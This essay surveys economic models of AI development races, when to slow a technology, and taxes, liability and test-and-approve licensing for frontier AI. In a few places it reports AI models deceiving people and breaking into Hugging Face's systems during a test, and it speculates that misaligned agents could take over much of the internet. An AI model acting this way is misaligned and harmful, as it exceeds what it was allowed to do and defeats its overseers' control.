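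The risk depends only on the restrictions of the most reckless player. A more careful player therefore gets no extra safety, and can improve its chance of winning by loosening its restrictions to match. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restriction, and the player who most wants to win determines how loose it is, however cautious the others would like to be. This is close to Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise.

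Competing developers have some reason not to become even more reckless. Taking more risk than everyone else makes a catastrophe more likely and may not improve the chance of winning by much, especially in a crowded field, where a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins. If winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding the catastrophe, then by Polborn's formula the temptation to go further is about 10% weaker with three developers than with two, and more than 60% weaker with ten. A single developer is safer still because it has no rival to beat, so the danger is greatest with two.

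That result depends on how much the players value winning. If they value it more than avoiding catastrophe, three players are worse than two under the same formula. Polborn also finds that when a tiny advantage is enough to decide the contest, all players drop every restriction, even if they care very little about winning.

The two models differ because they make different assumptions about what companies give up for safety. In Polborn's model, the only drawback of safety is a weaker product. In the later model, safety uses up a budget, and dividing the industry's resources among more firms moves money from safety to speed. Both effects probably exist in real companies. Neither model gives a regulator good grounds for approving or blocking a merger based only on the number of competitors.

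### When companies slow down by themselves

Real companies watch each other and can adjust their pace of development many times. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two profit-seeking firms that can do this would ever slow down without government intervention.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (as fast as it can go). A firm's capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold rises at a steady speed, g, which is less than one. The threshold stands for things like alignment research and the readiness of institutions, and the firms cannot speed it up. There is no danger as long as both firms' capabilities stay at or below the threshold.

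If the more advanced firm goes above the threshold, both firms face a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. The hazard rate may increase as that firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. In this model, racing means going at full speed whatever happens, while pacing means staying level with the safety threshold once the firms have reached it.

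Each unit of progress increases a firm's profit by a proportion α and reduces its rival's by a smaller proportion β. If both firms advance at full speed, their profits grow at α − β. Suppose, for example, that α is 7% a year and β is 3%, so profits grow by 4% a year when both race. Suppose also that safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5) and that the firms discount future profits at 8% a year. For simplicity, the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

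If both firms pace, their profits grow at 2% a year without any danger, and each dollar of current yearly profit is worth 1/(0.08 − 0.02), or about $16.70, to the firm's owners. If both race, profits grow at 4%, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. With a yearly hazard of h, each dollar is worth 1/(0.08 − 0.04 + h), which would be $25 with no hazard. The two values are equal when h is 2%, so the firms do better by pacing together only if the hazard is above 2% a year.

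| Hazard above the threshold | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | $20.00 | $16.70 | Only racing |
| 3% a year | $14.30 | $16.70 | Racing or pacing |
| 4% a year | $12.50 | $16.70 | Only pacing |

The lower cut-off is (1 − g)(α − β), which gives the 2%. Below it, no threat or promise can keep both firms at the threshold permanently, because either one can break away and earn at least as much as it would if both raced.

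The upper cut-off is (1 − g)α, or 3.5% in this example. When the hazard is between 2% and 3.5%, both firms would be better off pacing, but they can get stuck in a race. Suppose the hazard is 3% and one firm is certain to race. That firm will go above the threshold whatever the other does, so the other can't reduce the danger by slowing down. If the other firm drops to half speed, the value of each dollar of its profit falls from $14.30 to about $9.50.

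By contrast, a firm that is ahead and exactly on the threshold can slow down and prevent the danger until its rival catches up. Slowing to half speed costs it 3.5% a year in profit growth, so slowing benefits it if the hazard is higher than 3.5%, even if the rival never slows. Permanent racing therefore cannot be an equilibrium above the upper cut-off. The two cut-offs differ because a firm that slows alone loses customers to its rival, and would lose much less business if both slowed together.

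In the middle range, the firms can keep to a safe pace without a contract or a regulator if each threatens to race permanently once the other stops doing so. This works only if each expects the other to keep to the safe pace, because a firm that expects its rival to race does better by racing too.

Companies may not slow down if they have already gone too far ahead of safety. Existing models stay dangerous during a pause, so the firms would face that danger and give up growth until safety catches up. In an example with a 3% hazard, two evenly matched firms would pause if safety needed less than about 3.4 years to catch up, and race if it needed longer. This is one of the more worrying results, because companies become less willing to stop as they get further ahead of what anyone knows how to make safe.

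Faster safety research makes firms more willing to pace, because they give up less growth by keeping level with it. If safety advanced at 90% of full speed, firms would give up very little growth, and the cut-offs in the example would fall to 0.4% and 0.7%. Fudenberg and Koh also find that when the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, more patient firms are more willing to pace, because they give more weight to dangers later in the race.

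### Only their own lost profits

All these cut-offs are based on what the firms themselves would lose. The firms care about a disaster because it ends their profits, and they ignore the harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms counted some of that harm.

The firms in the example would race if the chance of disaster were 1.9% a year. If they kept racing for 20 years, the total chance of disaster would be about 32%.

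Or take the 1% hazard and suppose that each firm currently makes $10 billion a year in profit. Racing is worth about $67 billion more to the two firms together than pacing. If the disaster would cost everyone else $5 trillion, the expected cost of racing to other people is about $560 billion, discounted at the same 8%. Two companies can therefore agree fully about the risk, calculate correctly and still ignore most of the cost. Society might still be better off with the faster pace, because these figures leave out what customers gain from having better AI sooner.

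When companies choose to slow down, that is some evidence that they think the danger threatens their own business. We can infer much less when they keep racing, because a danger too small to worry shareholders may still be far too large for everyone else.

### What rivals cannot see

A company's threat to race deters its rival only if the company finds out when the rival has started racing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider the case where each firm's newest work stays hidden until release. A firm can then race in secret and build a permanent lead before its rival notices.

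The effect of this secrecy depends on how strong the reasons for pacing already were. In the worked example, with a hazard of 2.1%, just above the lower cut-off, pacing breaks down if progress stays hidden for more than about 14 months. With a hazard of 3%, pacing can hold with a delay of up to about 17 years. These limits are long because profits in the example grow slowly. If everything happened ten times as fast, including the hazards, the limits would be about six weeks and 21 months. Above the upper cut-off, pacing can hold however long progress stays hidden.

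AI companies can have a selfish reason to let in *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with employee-like access to a company's systems and practices. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. If an evaluator could tell rivals about a company's progress before release, the company would gain less by racing in secret and could more easily persuade others that it was not doing so.

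This version of the model assumes that hidden systems create no danger until the company deploys them, which is hard to accept because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. If unreleased models can cause a disaster, secrecy lets a company expose its rivals to a danger they don't know about and can't respond to.

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would join it. He said, "I think so." Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from that exchange. In its model, two firms each decide when to stop development for good. The danger comes from developing new systems, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

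If two competing firms can see each other perfectly and each knows that the other is rational, they always stop eventually, provided the danger of going further comes to outweigh the profit. A firm that stops then knows that its rival will see it and stop too. If news of a stop takes time to arrive, each firm would rather the other stopped first, because the first to stop loses ground until its rival notices. If the news travels very slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. If it travels fast enough, and there are some limits on how profits and hazards change, they stop after overshooting by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

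Distrust does more damage, because if each firm suspects strongly enough that its rival will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are in fact rational. With moderate trust, they may either stop together or race for ever. With more trust, a firm becomes willing to stop first, and two rational firms are less likely to race to the end. Musk's remark in September that research was unlikely to slow was therefore unhelpful even if true, because it gave other companies a reason to doubt that he would stop if they did.

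When trust is low, a modest improvement in monitoring could also leave companies less able to coordinate. Better monitoring helps a firm that stops first, because its rival learns about it sooner. But it also means that a firm loses less by continuing while it waits for proof that the other has stopped. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, faster news first eliminates an equilibrium in which both firms stop at once. A firm becomes willing to stop first only when the news is about four times faster still.

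### Which model fits the companies?

Competition can make companies spend too little on safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this mechanism as familiar and focuses on the size of the effect. The models differ more on whether one company's restraint can achieve anything.

In the example of the two launches, restraint achieves nothing because the rival goes ahead anyway, but in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, it can lead the rival to slow down too. The clearest way to tell which situation applies would be to watch how companies respond when a competitor verifiably slows down for a long time. If they continue at full speed, a company that voluntarily pauses mostly gives away its lead. If they also slow down, companies may be in the middle range, where they can restrain each other.

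The recent delays at OpenAI and Anthropic are only a rough version of this test. It looks as if one company held back because the other did, but threats of legislation could also explain the delays, and Anthropic's delay of about six weeks is too short to show whether companies could sustain such restraint.

Several chief executives called for a slower pace within two months of the Hugging Face break-in. This suggests that companies do take the harm from a disaster into account, since bad news about the danger should not have changed anyone's mind if that harm cancelled out. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a change of mind might happen if the break-in led companies to raise their estimate of the hazard. But supporting a slowdown in public requires little sacrifice, and a company trapped in a race would also want a government to slow everyone down. How companies use their money and computing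 time would be better evidence than what their executives say.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies neglect catastrophic risks even though competition pushes them to prevent many ordinary accidents. As evidence, it cites a growing number of reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. These reports support the general idea of a race, but they don't help much in choosing between models of that race, since nearly all the models predict hurried testing. It would be more useful to know whether companies hurry most after a rival's release, and whether they take more time when the rival does.

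The effect of information about rivals should be easier to observe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams become more reckless when they can compare their skills, because each team chooses only once and the loser gets nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms benefit from seeing each other because they can respond and the race continues. If embedded evaluators begin to share what they learn, companies might rush when they hear that a rival is about to finish, but not when they hear that it is keeping to an agreed speed. Evaluators may therefore do more good by confirming that companies are keeping to limits than by publishing a ranking of secret models.

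Researchers could test the effect of the number of competitors after a merger or bankruptcy. They could check whether the remaining companies spent a larger share of their computing power on safety, as Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn would predict, or whether a race between two survivors became more reckless, as in Polborn's earlier model. They would need figures that companies don't normally publish, and something else would probably change at the same time, making the effect harder to isolate.

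Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two players run imaginary AI companies. In each round, a player can choose safe development, which costs money and moves the company forward by 1 step, or unsafe development, which moves it forward by 1.5 steps but increases the risk of a setback. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds, and the company in front wins a prize, which the players share if they are tied.

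*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people's choices in an AI race depended mainly on the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or their position in the race. It found that falling behind led people to take more risks. If companies behave the same way, the company that most needs watching is the one that has just lost ground, and a safety rule that binds only the leader will not cover it.

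In the two-company game, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, so the game can't show how people behave when one company's mistake would ruin everyone. Volunteers in an experiment also aren't much like executives with $900 billion of commitments. Researchers can't simply replace the volunteers with AI models to run more races, because *Humans Are More Diverse* found that frontier language models followed more extreme strategies than people did.

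## When is it worth slowing a valuable technology?

Companies in a race go too fast partly because each fears the others. A planner who controlled the whole industry and counted everyone's interests would have no rivals to fear, but would still have to choose a pace, and delay also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Economists who have studied the best pace disagree, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people find out that a technology is dangerous and whether they can undo a mistake.

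### Sectors that cannot switch back

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy whose many sectors all use an old technology. A new technology is improving faster, and each sector can switch to it at any time. But there may be a disaster, in which the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses. Sectors that have switched would then do damage every year, and some would be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that students learned less with them.

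Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but every safe year makes it less likely. Suppose the planner initially thinks there is a 20% chance that one is coming and, if so, about a 5% chance that it arrives in any given year. After 20 safe years the estimate that one is coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. A sector that waits to adopt the technology benefits from this information and cannot get stuck with the technology in the meantime.

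Suppose a sector produces $100 million a year with the old technology and would produce $150 million with the new one. Switching now would gain it $50 million this year, but with a 1% chance that a disaster arrives this year and the sector can't switch back. It would then lose the output of the old technology, which grows at 2% a year. If the planner discounts the future at 5%, that output is worth 100/(0.05 − 0.02), or about $3.3 billion. The sector would also have to keep using a technology that does more damage than it is worth. If the damage is 1.22 times the new technology's output, the net harm starts at $33 million a year and grows with that output at 3% a year, for a total of 33/(0.05 − 0.03), or about $1.7 billion. The two losses add up to about $5 billion, so a 1% chance of them is an expected loss of about $50 million, the same as the gain from switching.

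This sector is on the borderline. Those that would do less damage should switch now, and those that would do more should wait. Acemoglu and Lensman's general rule for finding the borderline is:

(L − α)/(ρ − gN) = (α − 1/Q)/(μλη) − (1/Q)/(ρ − gO)

- L is the damage threshold. A sector should switch if its yearly damage after a disaster, divided by the quality of the new technology, would be below L.
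- α is the sector's output per unit of the new technology's quality, here 1.
- Q is the quality of the new technology divided by that of the old one, here 1.5.
- ρ is the discount rate, here 5%.
- gN and gO are the yearly growth rates of the new and old technologies, here 3% and 2%.
- μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that a sector cannot switch back. Multiplied together they give the 1%, for example if μ is 40%, λ is 5% and η is one half.

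Suppose the new technology improves by 4% a year instead of 3%. For the borderline sector, the net harm from getting stuck doubles to $3.3 billion, because the planner divides by 0.01 instead of 0.02. The expected loss rises to $67 million, so the sector should wait. The threshold L falls from 1.22 to 1.11. If sectors' damages range evenly from one to five times their output, the share that should switch falls from 5.6% to 2.8%.

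Counterintuitively, a more promising technology should spread more slowly. A year's delay costs the sector $50 million however fast the technology improves, since the sector can switch next year to whatever version exists by then. But getting stuck with a fast-improving technology is worse if, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, damage grows in step with capability, as when an AI that writes better also writes better disinformation.

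The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. Faster growth would make such a sector better off even if it were stuck with the new technology, so it should switch sooner if the technology improves faster.

### Forty years or sixty

Acemoglu and Lensman's example uses a 4% discount rate and a 20% initial chance that a disaster is coming, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it takes an average of 20 years to arrive. Half the sectors that have switched to the new technology would then be unable to switch back, and the damage they cause would be one to five times their output. The two technologies start out equally good, and the old one improves by 2% a year.

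The planner should take about 40 years to move every sector over to the new technology if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. By the rule above, the first sectors should adopt the faster technology after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower one, because it overtakes the old technology sooner. But after 30 safe years, only about 14% of sectors should be using the faster technology, compared with 29% for the slower one.

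These long delays depend on sectors staying stuck forever. If a stuck sector in the earlier example could escape after ten years, the threshold would rise to about 4.0 with 3% growth and 3.9 with 4% growth. Most sectors should then switch immediately, and the growth rate would hardly matter. Schools could probably get rid of a harmful chatbot within ten years. But nobody can recall a powerful open-weight model once people have copied it, so Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for waiting is much stronger for such models.

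Unregulated companies would adopt the technology too early, because others would bear much of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Pervasive disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so the platform would be among the first to adopt the technology when it should be among the last. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes or temporary bans in the riskiest sectors could bring companies' decisions closer to what a social planner would choose.

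### Learning by use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger as time passes, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by saying that people can recognise many misuses before the technology is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and asks what changes if people can learn about harm only by using the technology.

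Suppose an AI tutor would bring schools $10 billion a year in benefits, but there is a 30% chance that it would also do $40 billion in damage every year. The expected damage is $12 billion a year, so a planner who learned nothing from experience would keep it out. Now suppose that a year of use in every school would reveal any harm, and that schools could then drop the tutor. The first year still loses $2 billion on average, but there is a 70% chance that the tutor is safe and brings another $10 billion in the second year. Ignoring discounting, the planner gains an average of $5 billion over the two years by trying it at once. A trial is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below 40%, compared with 25% if nobody learns anything.

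If schools can't drop the tutor after trying it, the planner should be more careful. With a 30% chance of harm, the planner should now keep the tutor out of schools. With a 20% chance, the planner should start with two thirds of schools and extend the tutor to the rest if no harm appears in the first year. This assumes, as Gans does, that the chance of noticing harm is proportional to the number of users. With a 26% chance, the tutor would lose money on average in the first year, but it would still be worth trying in just under half of schools because of what the planner might learn.

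Like Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans uses education as an example, but to argue the opposite. AI might make students lazy at first and later give them better ways to learn, and no laboratory test could show how that would turn out across a whole school system. Both arguments could be right, in which case the sensible policy is to let some schools try AI while others wait. In the opinion piece *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments of this kind instead of a pause.

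Gans is mostly concerned with misinformation, lost jobs and weak cybersecurity, which societies can notice and respond to. Learning about a technology's risks by using it is a terrible method when the first serious failure could kill millions of people. It also works badly for harms that take years to show, since a year without bad news is weak evidence of safety. A planner could reasonably introduce AI tutors in schools quickly while holding back a model that might help someone make a virus.

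### How much risk is progress worth?

Acemoglu and Lensman measure disasters in lost output, which makes little sense if the disaster would kill everyone. Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) instead compares the benefits of AI with the risk of human extinction. Judging by what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of dying, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption per person.

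Suppose each year of using advanced AI makes everyone 10% richer but has a 1% chance of ending humanity. If a life is worth six times consumption, a 1% chance of losing it is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so AI is worth using. If the risk is 2% a year, the loss is 12% and AI isn't worth using.

Even with the lower risk, people should stop using AI at some point, because as they get richer they value staying alive more and extra consumption less. When they should stop depends on their risk aversion, which economists write as γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, and people should stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have taken a 33% risk of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are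 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

Jones also considers a single decision to adopt AI that carries all its risk at once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and 200-year lives | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
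| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth would justify only a 7% risk. On Jones's scale, where death is 0, the average American's wellbeing is now 6, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. Ordinary growth would also provide part of that improvement without AI.

Longer lives make a much bigger difference, because people are risking years of life to gain more years of life, and extra years don't lose value as they add up, the way extra money does. If AI really would double life expectancy, this is a serious argument against slowing down. But if the planner hardly discounts the future, Jones's formula implies that doubling life expectancy is worth even a 90% risk of extinction. That result is a better reason to distrust the formula than to take the gamble. Jones points out that the formula treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than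 the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would disagree.

The table compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. A slowdown only postpones the benefits, so it is much easier to justify. Jones notes that waiting may be best while safety work is still reducing the risk, and the same formulas give a rough estimate of how much reduction is enough. Suppose γ is 2 and adopting AI today would carry a 2% risk of extinction. If AI only speeds up growth, a year's delay must bring the risk below about 1.84% to be worthwhile. If AI also doubles life expectancy, the delay must bring the risk below about 1.38%, because many people who might have lived much longer would die during that year.

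The blog post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds pauses to Jones's model. Its original calculations contained a coding error. In the corrected version, a pause is best in some cases.

### The risks of standing still

All this assumes that a world without advanced AI is safe. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that dangerous technologies already exist, so a world that stopped developing would stay exposed to them. They argue that growth can reduce the danger by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making societies rich enough to spend more on safety.

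An earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), explains the argument with a thought experiment in which a shock returns the world to its condition in 1924. Each year might be safer than a year is now, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If the shock kept recurring, a catastrophe would eventually happen.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the danger from technologies that already exist *state risk*. Suppose humanity faces a hazard rate of 0.1% a year until it develops good protection. The total risk is about 9.5% if that takes 100 years, and about 4.9% if faster progress shortens it to 50. In their main numerical example, humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises this by about 0.7 percentage points.

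Developing new technology can also be dangerous in itself, a danger called *transition risk*. If each experiment is equally likely to go wrong at any pace, slowing down only spreads the same total risk over more years. But doing many experiments at once might be more dangerous. If doubling the pace makes each year four times as dangerous, humanity finishes the experiments in half the time but takes twice the total risk. Slowing down then makes people safer, unless the state risk during the extra years outweighs the benefit.

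Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the safest rate of progress is usually above zero and may be high, so permanent stagnation is usually not the safest choice. But the safest rate could still be well below the current one. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary in a business newsletter, therefore goes too far in treating their work as a general case against slowing down.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also have in mind an acceleration of all technology together, including vaccines and other protections. The 2024 version gives an example without this balance, in which safeguards improve on a fixed timetable however fast everything else progresses. Humanity then has some chance of surviving forever if the dangerous technology grows slowly enough, but faster growth makes an eventual catastrophe certain. This example resembles Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold, and it probably describes frontier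 AI better than a balanced acceleration does.

The benefit of getting rich also depends on governments spending the money well. In most of their analysis, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that policy responds optimally to danger, though they acknowledge Shulman and Thornley's argument that real policy falls far short. They say their results are not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies, since much of the benefit of growth comes from bringing strict regulation sooner.

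### Slowing use and slowing research

Most of these economists write about when people should start using a technology. The pacing Amodei wants would slow research instead, and businesses could still adopt existing models as fast as they liked.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the new technology keeps improving even if nobody uses it, so waiting to adopt it costs little. Slowing research costs more. In the earlier example, a sector would produce $150 million with a technology improving by 4% a year. Leaving aside the risk of disaster, a sector that waits a year to switch loses about $50 million and then gets the same technology it would have had anyway. If research stops for a year, the sector stays a year behind permanently, which costs nearly $600 million in today's money. A research slowdown would also reduce the damage a disaster could do, but Acemoglu and Lensman's 40 or 60 years is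 not an estimate of how long to slow research.

Their more basic point does apply to research. Waiting before an irreversible step can be worthwhile if people learn something in the meantime. Developing a model may be such a step if someone could steal the model or it could escape. Limits on use would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test.

Gans's argument applies in a different form. Developers may need to build fairly strong models to learn how strong models go wrong, but they can study them without selling them to the public. Jones's comparison of risks and benefits applies equally to building and using a model, as long as it is clear which of the two creates the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument applies least well, because development of most other technologies would continue during a slowdown in frontier AI. Their argument would matter more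 if AI had become the main source of new vaccines and defences, since slowing AI would then delay those too.

### What to do with the time

Amodei objects to the 2023 pause because he thinks researchers had no good use for the extra time. That year's models couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can examine, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that if developers had an extra year or two before models become critically powerful, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

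Amodei also thinks the time available is shrinking. He says AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of *recursive self-improvement*, in which companies use AI systems to build more capable ones, which then do the same. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

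In Jones's terms, delaying AI development by a year in 2023 might have reduced the risk by too little to be worthwhile, while the same delay now might reduce it by a lot. Someone could therefore have opposed a pause in 2023 and support a slowdown now without changing their mind about the danger.

But Amodei may be too dismissive of the pause proposed in 2023. The open letter that year asked companies and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, audited by independent experts. They could have started this work with weak models. Amodei now wants outside evaluators inside every frontier company, and it would help if those evaluators already had three years of experience.

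Deciding when to stop waiting for better models to study is also hard. Researchers will probably learn more from next year's models than from this year's, just as they learn more from this year's than from those of 2023. Someone could use the same argument to put off a slowdown every year, until the models were too dangerous to study safely. Amodei answers that current models are already informative enough and that the next ones may be able to do catastrophic damage. The first claim is fairly convincing, because developers have now seen models deceive people and break into other companies' systems. The second is a forecast, and his figure of 6 to 12 months is a personal judgement. Nobody has measured how much a month of alignment research reduces the risk, and a planner would need at least a rough estimate to decide how long a slowdown should last.

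## Can AI risk be taxed, insured or licensed?

Even a government that knew the best pace for AI would need a way to make companies keep to it. It could charge them for the harm they might do, limit what they build, or decide which models they may release. It could also leave enforcement to courts and insurers. All these methods can work in theory, but each requires someone to estimate the danger, and they fail in different ways when the estimate is bad.

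### Putting a price on danger

Suppose a company would earn $3 billion by releasing a model that has a 10% chance of doing $50 billion of damage to other people. A Pigouvian tax equal to the expected damage, $5 billion, would stop the release. If a safeguard costing $1 billion cut the chance of damage to 2%, the tax would fall to $1 billion, and the company could pay for both and still make $1 billion. The main attraction of a tax over a ban is that the company profits from making its model safer.

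But the regulator has to know the odds. Suppose it wrongly thinks the model has a 2% chance of doing damage without the safeguard and a 0.4% chance with it. Adding the safeguard would save the company only $800 million in tax, so it releases the model without it. The company then pays $1 billion in tax on an expected $5 billion of damage. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the expected damage that such a low tax leaves out, here $4 billion, an unpriced externality.

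*Toward a Pigouvian State* argues that agencies usually have the legal authority to impose Pigouvian taxes but hardly ever use it, and issue detailed orders instead. The paper calls this a massive failure. That criticism seems fair for smoke, which an inspector can measure at the chimney, but a regulator taxing AI would have to price disasters that have never happened.

A government can avoid estimating the odds of harm by charging companies only for damage that occurs, much as liability law does. Each company then has to estimate the odds itself. It probably knows its own model better than a regulator does, but it may also be too biased in the model's favor to judge the risk accurately.

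### Optimistic developers

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, examine what happens when a developer believes its model is safer than society thinks, and outsiders can't tell how optimistic the developer is. The developer can release the model to everyone at once or first try it on a limited number of customers.

In a simplified example, a developer has a million potential customers, who would each pay $1,000 a year for a model. If the model is harmful, each customer's use does $4,000 of damage a year to other people. The regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that it is harmful, and the developer thinks 20%. A one-year test might reveal whether it is harmful, and the developer could then release the model to everyone for a second year or withdraw it. The chance that the test reveals this is the square root of the share of customers who take part,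 so a test on a quarter of them has a 50% chance.

The regulator estimates that each test customer causes $2,000 of damage on average and gains $1,000, so society loses $1,000 per customer. Learning whether the model is safe is worth $500 million, because there is a 50% chance that it is safe and would bring $1 billion in benefits in the second year. The best test has 62,500 customers. It costs $62.5 million and has a 25% chance of revealing whether the model is safe, a chance worth $125 million.

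If the government taxes only damage that has occurred, the developer expects to pay $800 per customer. It earns $1,000, so it skips the test and releases the model to everyone. The regulator expects society to lose $1 billion that year.

The regulator could instead charge $2,000 per customer in advance, based on its own estimate. That would prevent the immediate release, but the developer would run too large a test, because it is 80% sure the results will let it sell to everyone. The regulator could correct this by charging $2,600 per test customer, but then a developer who shared the regulator's view would run too small a test.

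| Rule | Customers in the optimist's first year | Customers if the developer agrees with the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on realised damage | 1,000,000 | 62,500 |
| Tax of $2,000 per customer | 160,000 | 62,500 |
| Tax of $2,600 per test customer | 62,500 | about 24,400 |
| Test limited to 62,500 | 62,500 | 62,500 |

The right tax therefore depends on what each developer believes. Asking developers does not help, because they can lower their tax by pretending to be more pessimistic than they are.

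The last row shows the first stage of the policy Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. The regulator limits the size of the test, then uses the results to approve a full release or order the developer to withdraw the model. Both developers in the example want to sell as much as the limit allows, so both run the best test without the regulator needing to find out what they believe.

This is a stronger argument against relying on lawsuits than against taxing in advance. In the paper, even a simple tax leads to the right final decision, because it charges nothing for a model that is worth releasing and takes all the revenue from one that is not, but it doesn't lead to the right test size. Guerreiro and colleagues also show that a tax could match their policy exactly if it took all the revenue of a developer that chose any other test size, but such a tax would in effect be a licence. Limited liability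 weakens lawsuits further, but the test-and-approve policy still works.

"Best" here means best by the regulator's estimate. If the developer is right that the chance of harm is 20%, releasing the model immediately would bring an average benefit of $200 per customer, and the test would only delay that benefit. Although the policy protects people from an overconfident developer, it doesn't correct for excessive caution by the regulator.

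The policy also fits some dangers much better than others. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that damage grows with the number of users, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test that required no customers. A trial on 62,500 customers would also probably miss a disaster that needs a rare combination of circumstances. The policy also requires that the regulator be able to withdraw the model afterwards. When a release is irreversible, as with open-weight models, the regulator can only decide once whether to allow it, based on what it knows beforehand.

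Financial regulators already use a version of this approach. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test new products on limited numbers of customers under supervision, and more than 50 regulators have adopted the idea. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example from AI. In April 2026, it gave a restricted group access to the Claude Mythos model before any wider release. They recall that when they first presented their work, people found it implausible that a company would hold a product back to learn about its risks. Anthropic did so with Mythos, but it is unusually worried about AI, and the policy is meant for developers that are less worried.

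### When everyone agrees on the odds

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) is more favourable to taxes. In its model, two versions of a new technology compete, either may turn out to be harmful, and people learn whether they are harmful by using them. Under some assumptions about how research works, a tax equal to the expected harm leads companies to use the right version and researchers to work on the right one.

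The main difference is that everyone in Gans's model has the same estimate of the danger, so the regulator can base the tax on its own estimate without worrying about what companies believe. Gans's tax also begins after the first round of learning, so it avoids the problem Guerreiro and colleagues describe with the size of the test. The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because in both a tax can guide the final decision about release.

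For frontier AI, it seems safer to assume that people disagree about the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that even winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, disagree about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about it, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have called such fears overblown. Even a developer that worries about AI in general may be too confident about its own model.

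Gans is sceptical of bans, partly because further research can make a harmful technology worth using. For example, if the current version brings $100 million in benefits and does $150 million in harm, an improved version that doubled the benefits and did the same harm would be worth using. A tax leaves companies free to develop it, but a ban on using the technology removes their reason to try. A ban on research is even worse in the model, because people keep using the harmful version.

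Gans's argument for continuing research depends on harm staying the same while the technology improves. A model that is twice as useful to programmers may also be twice as useful to hackers. If so, further research could produce something with $200 million in benefits and $300 million in harm, and the argument would no longer hold.

### Price or cap?

A regulator may also misjudge how much companies gain from going faster. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out whether a price instrument, such as a tax, or a quantity instrument, such as a cap, works better when this happens. As Guerreiro and colleagues explain in the 2025 version of their paper, a cap is better when marginal costs are flatter than marginal benefits. Here the cost is what a company gives up by slowing down and the benefit is the harm prevented, so a cap is better if the harm from each further step rises faster than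 the company's gain from it falls.

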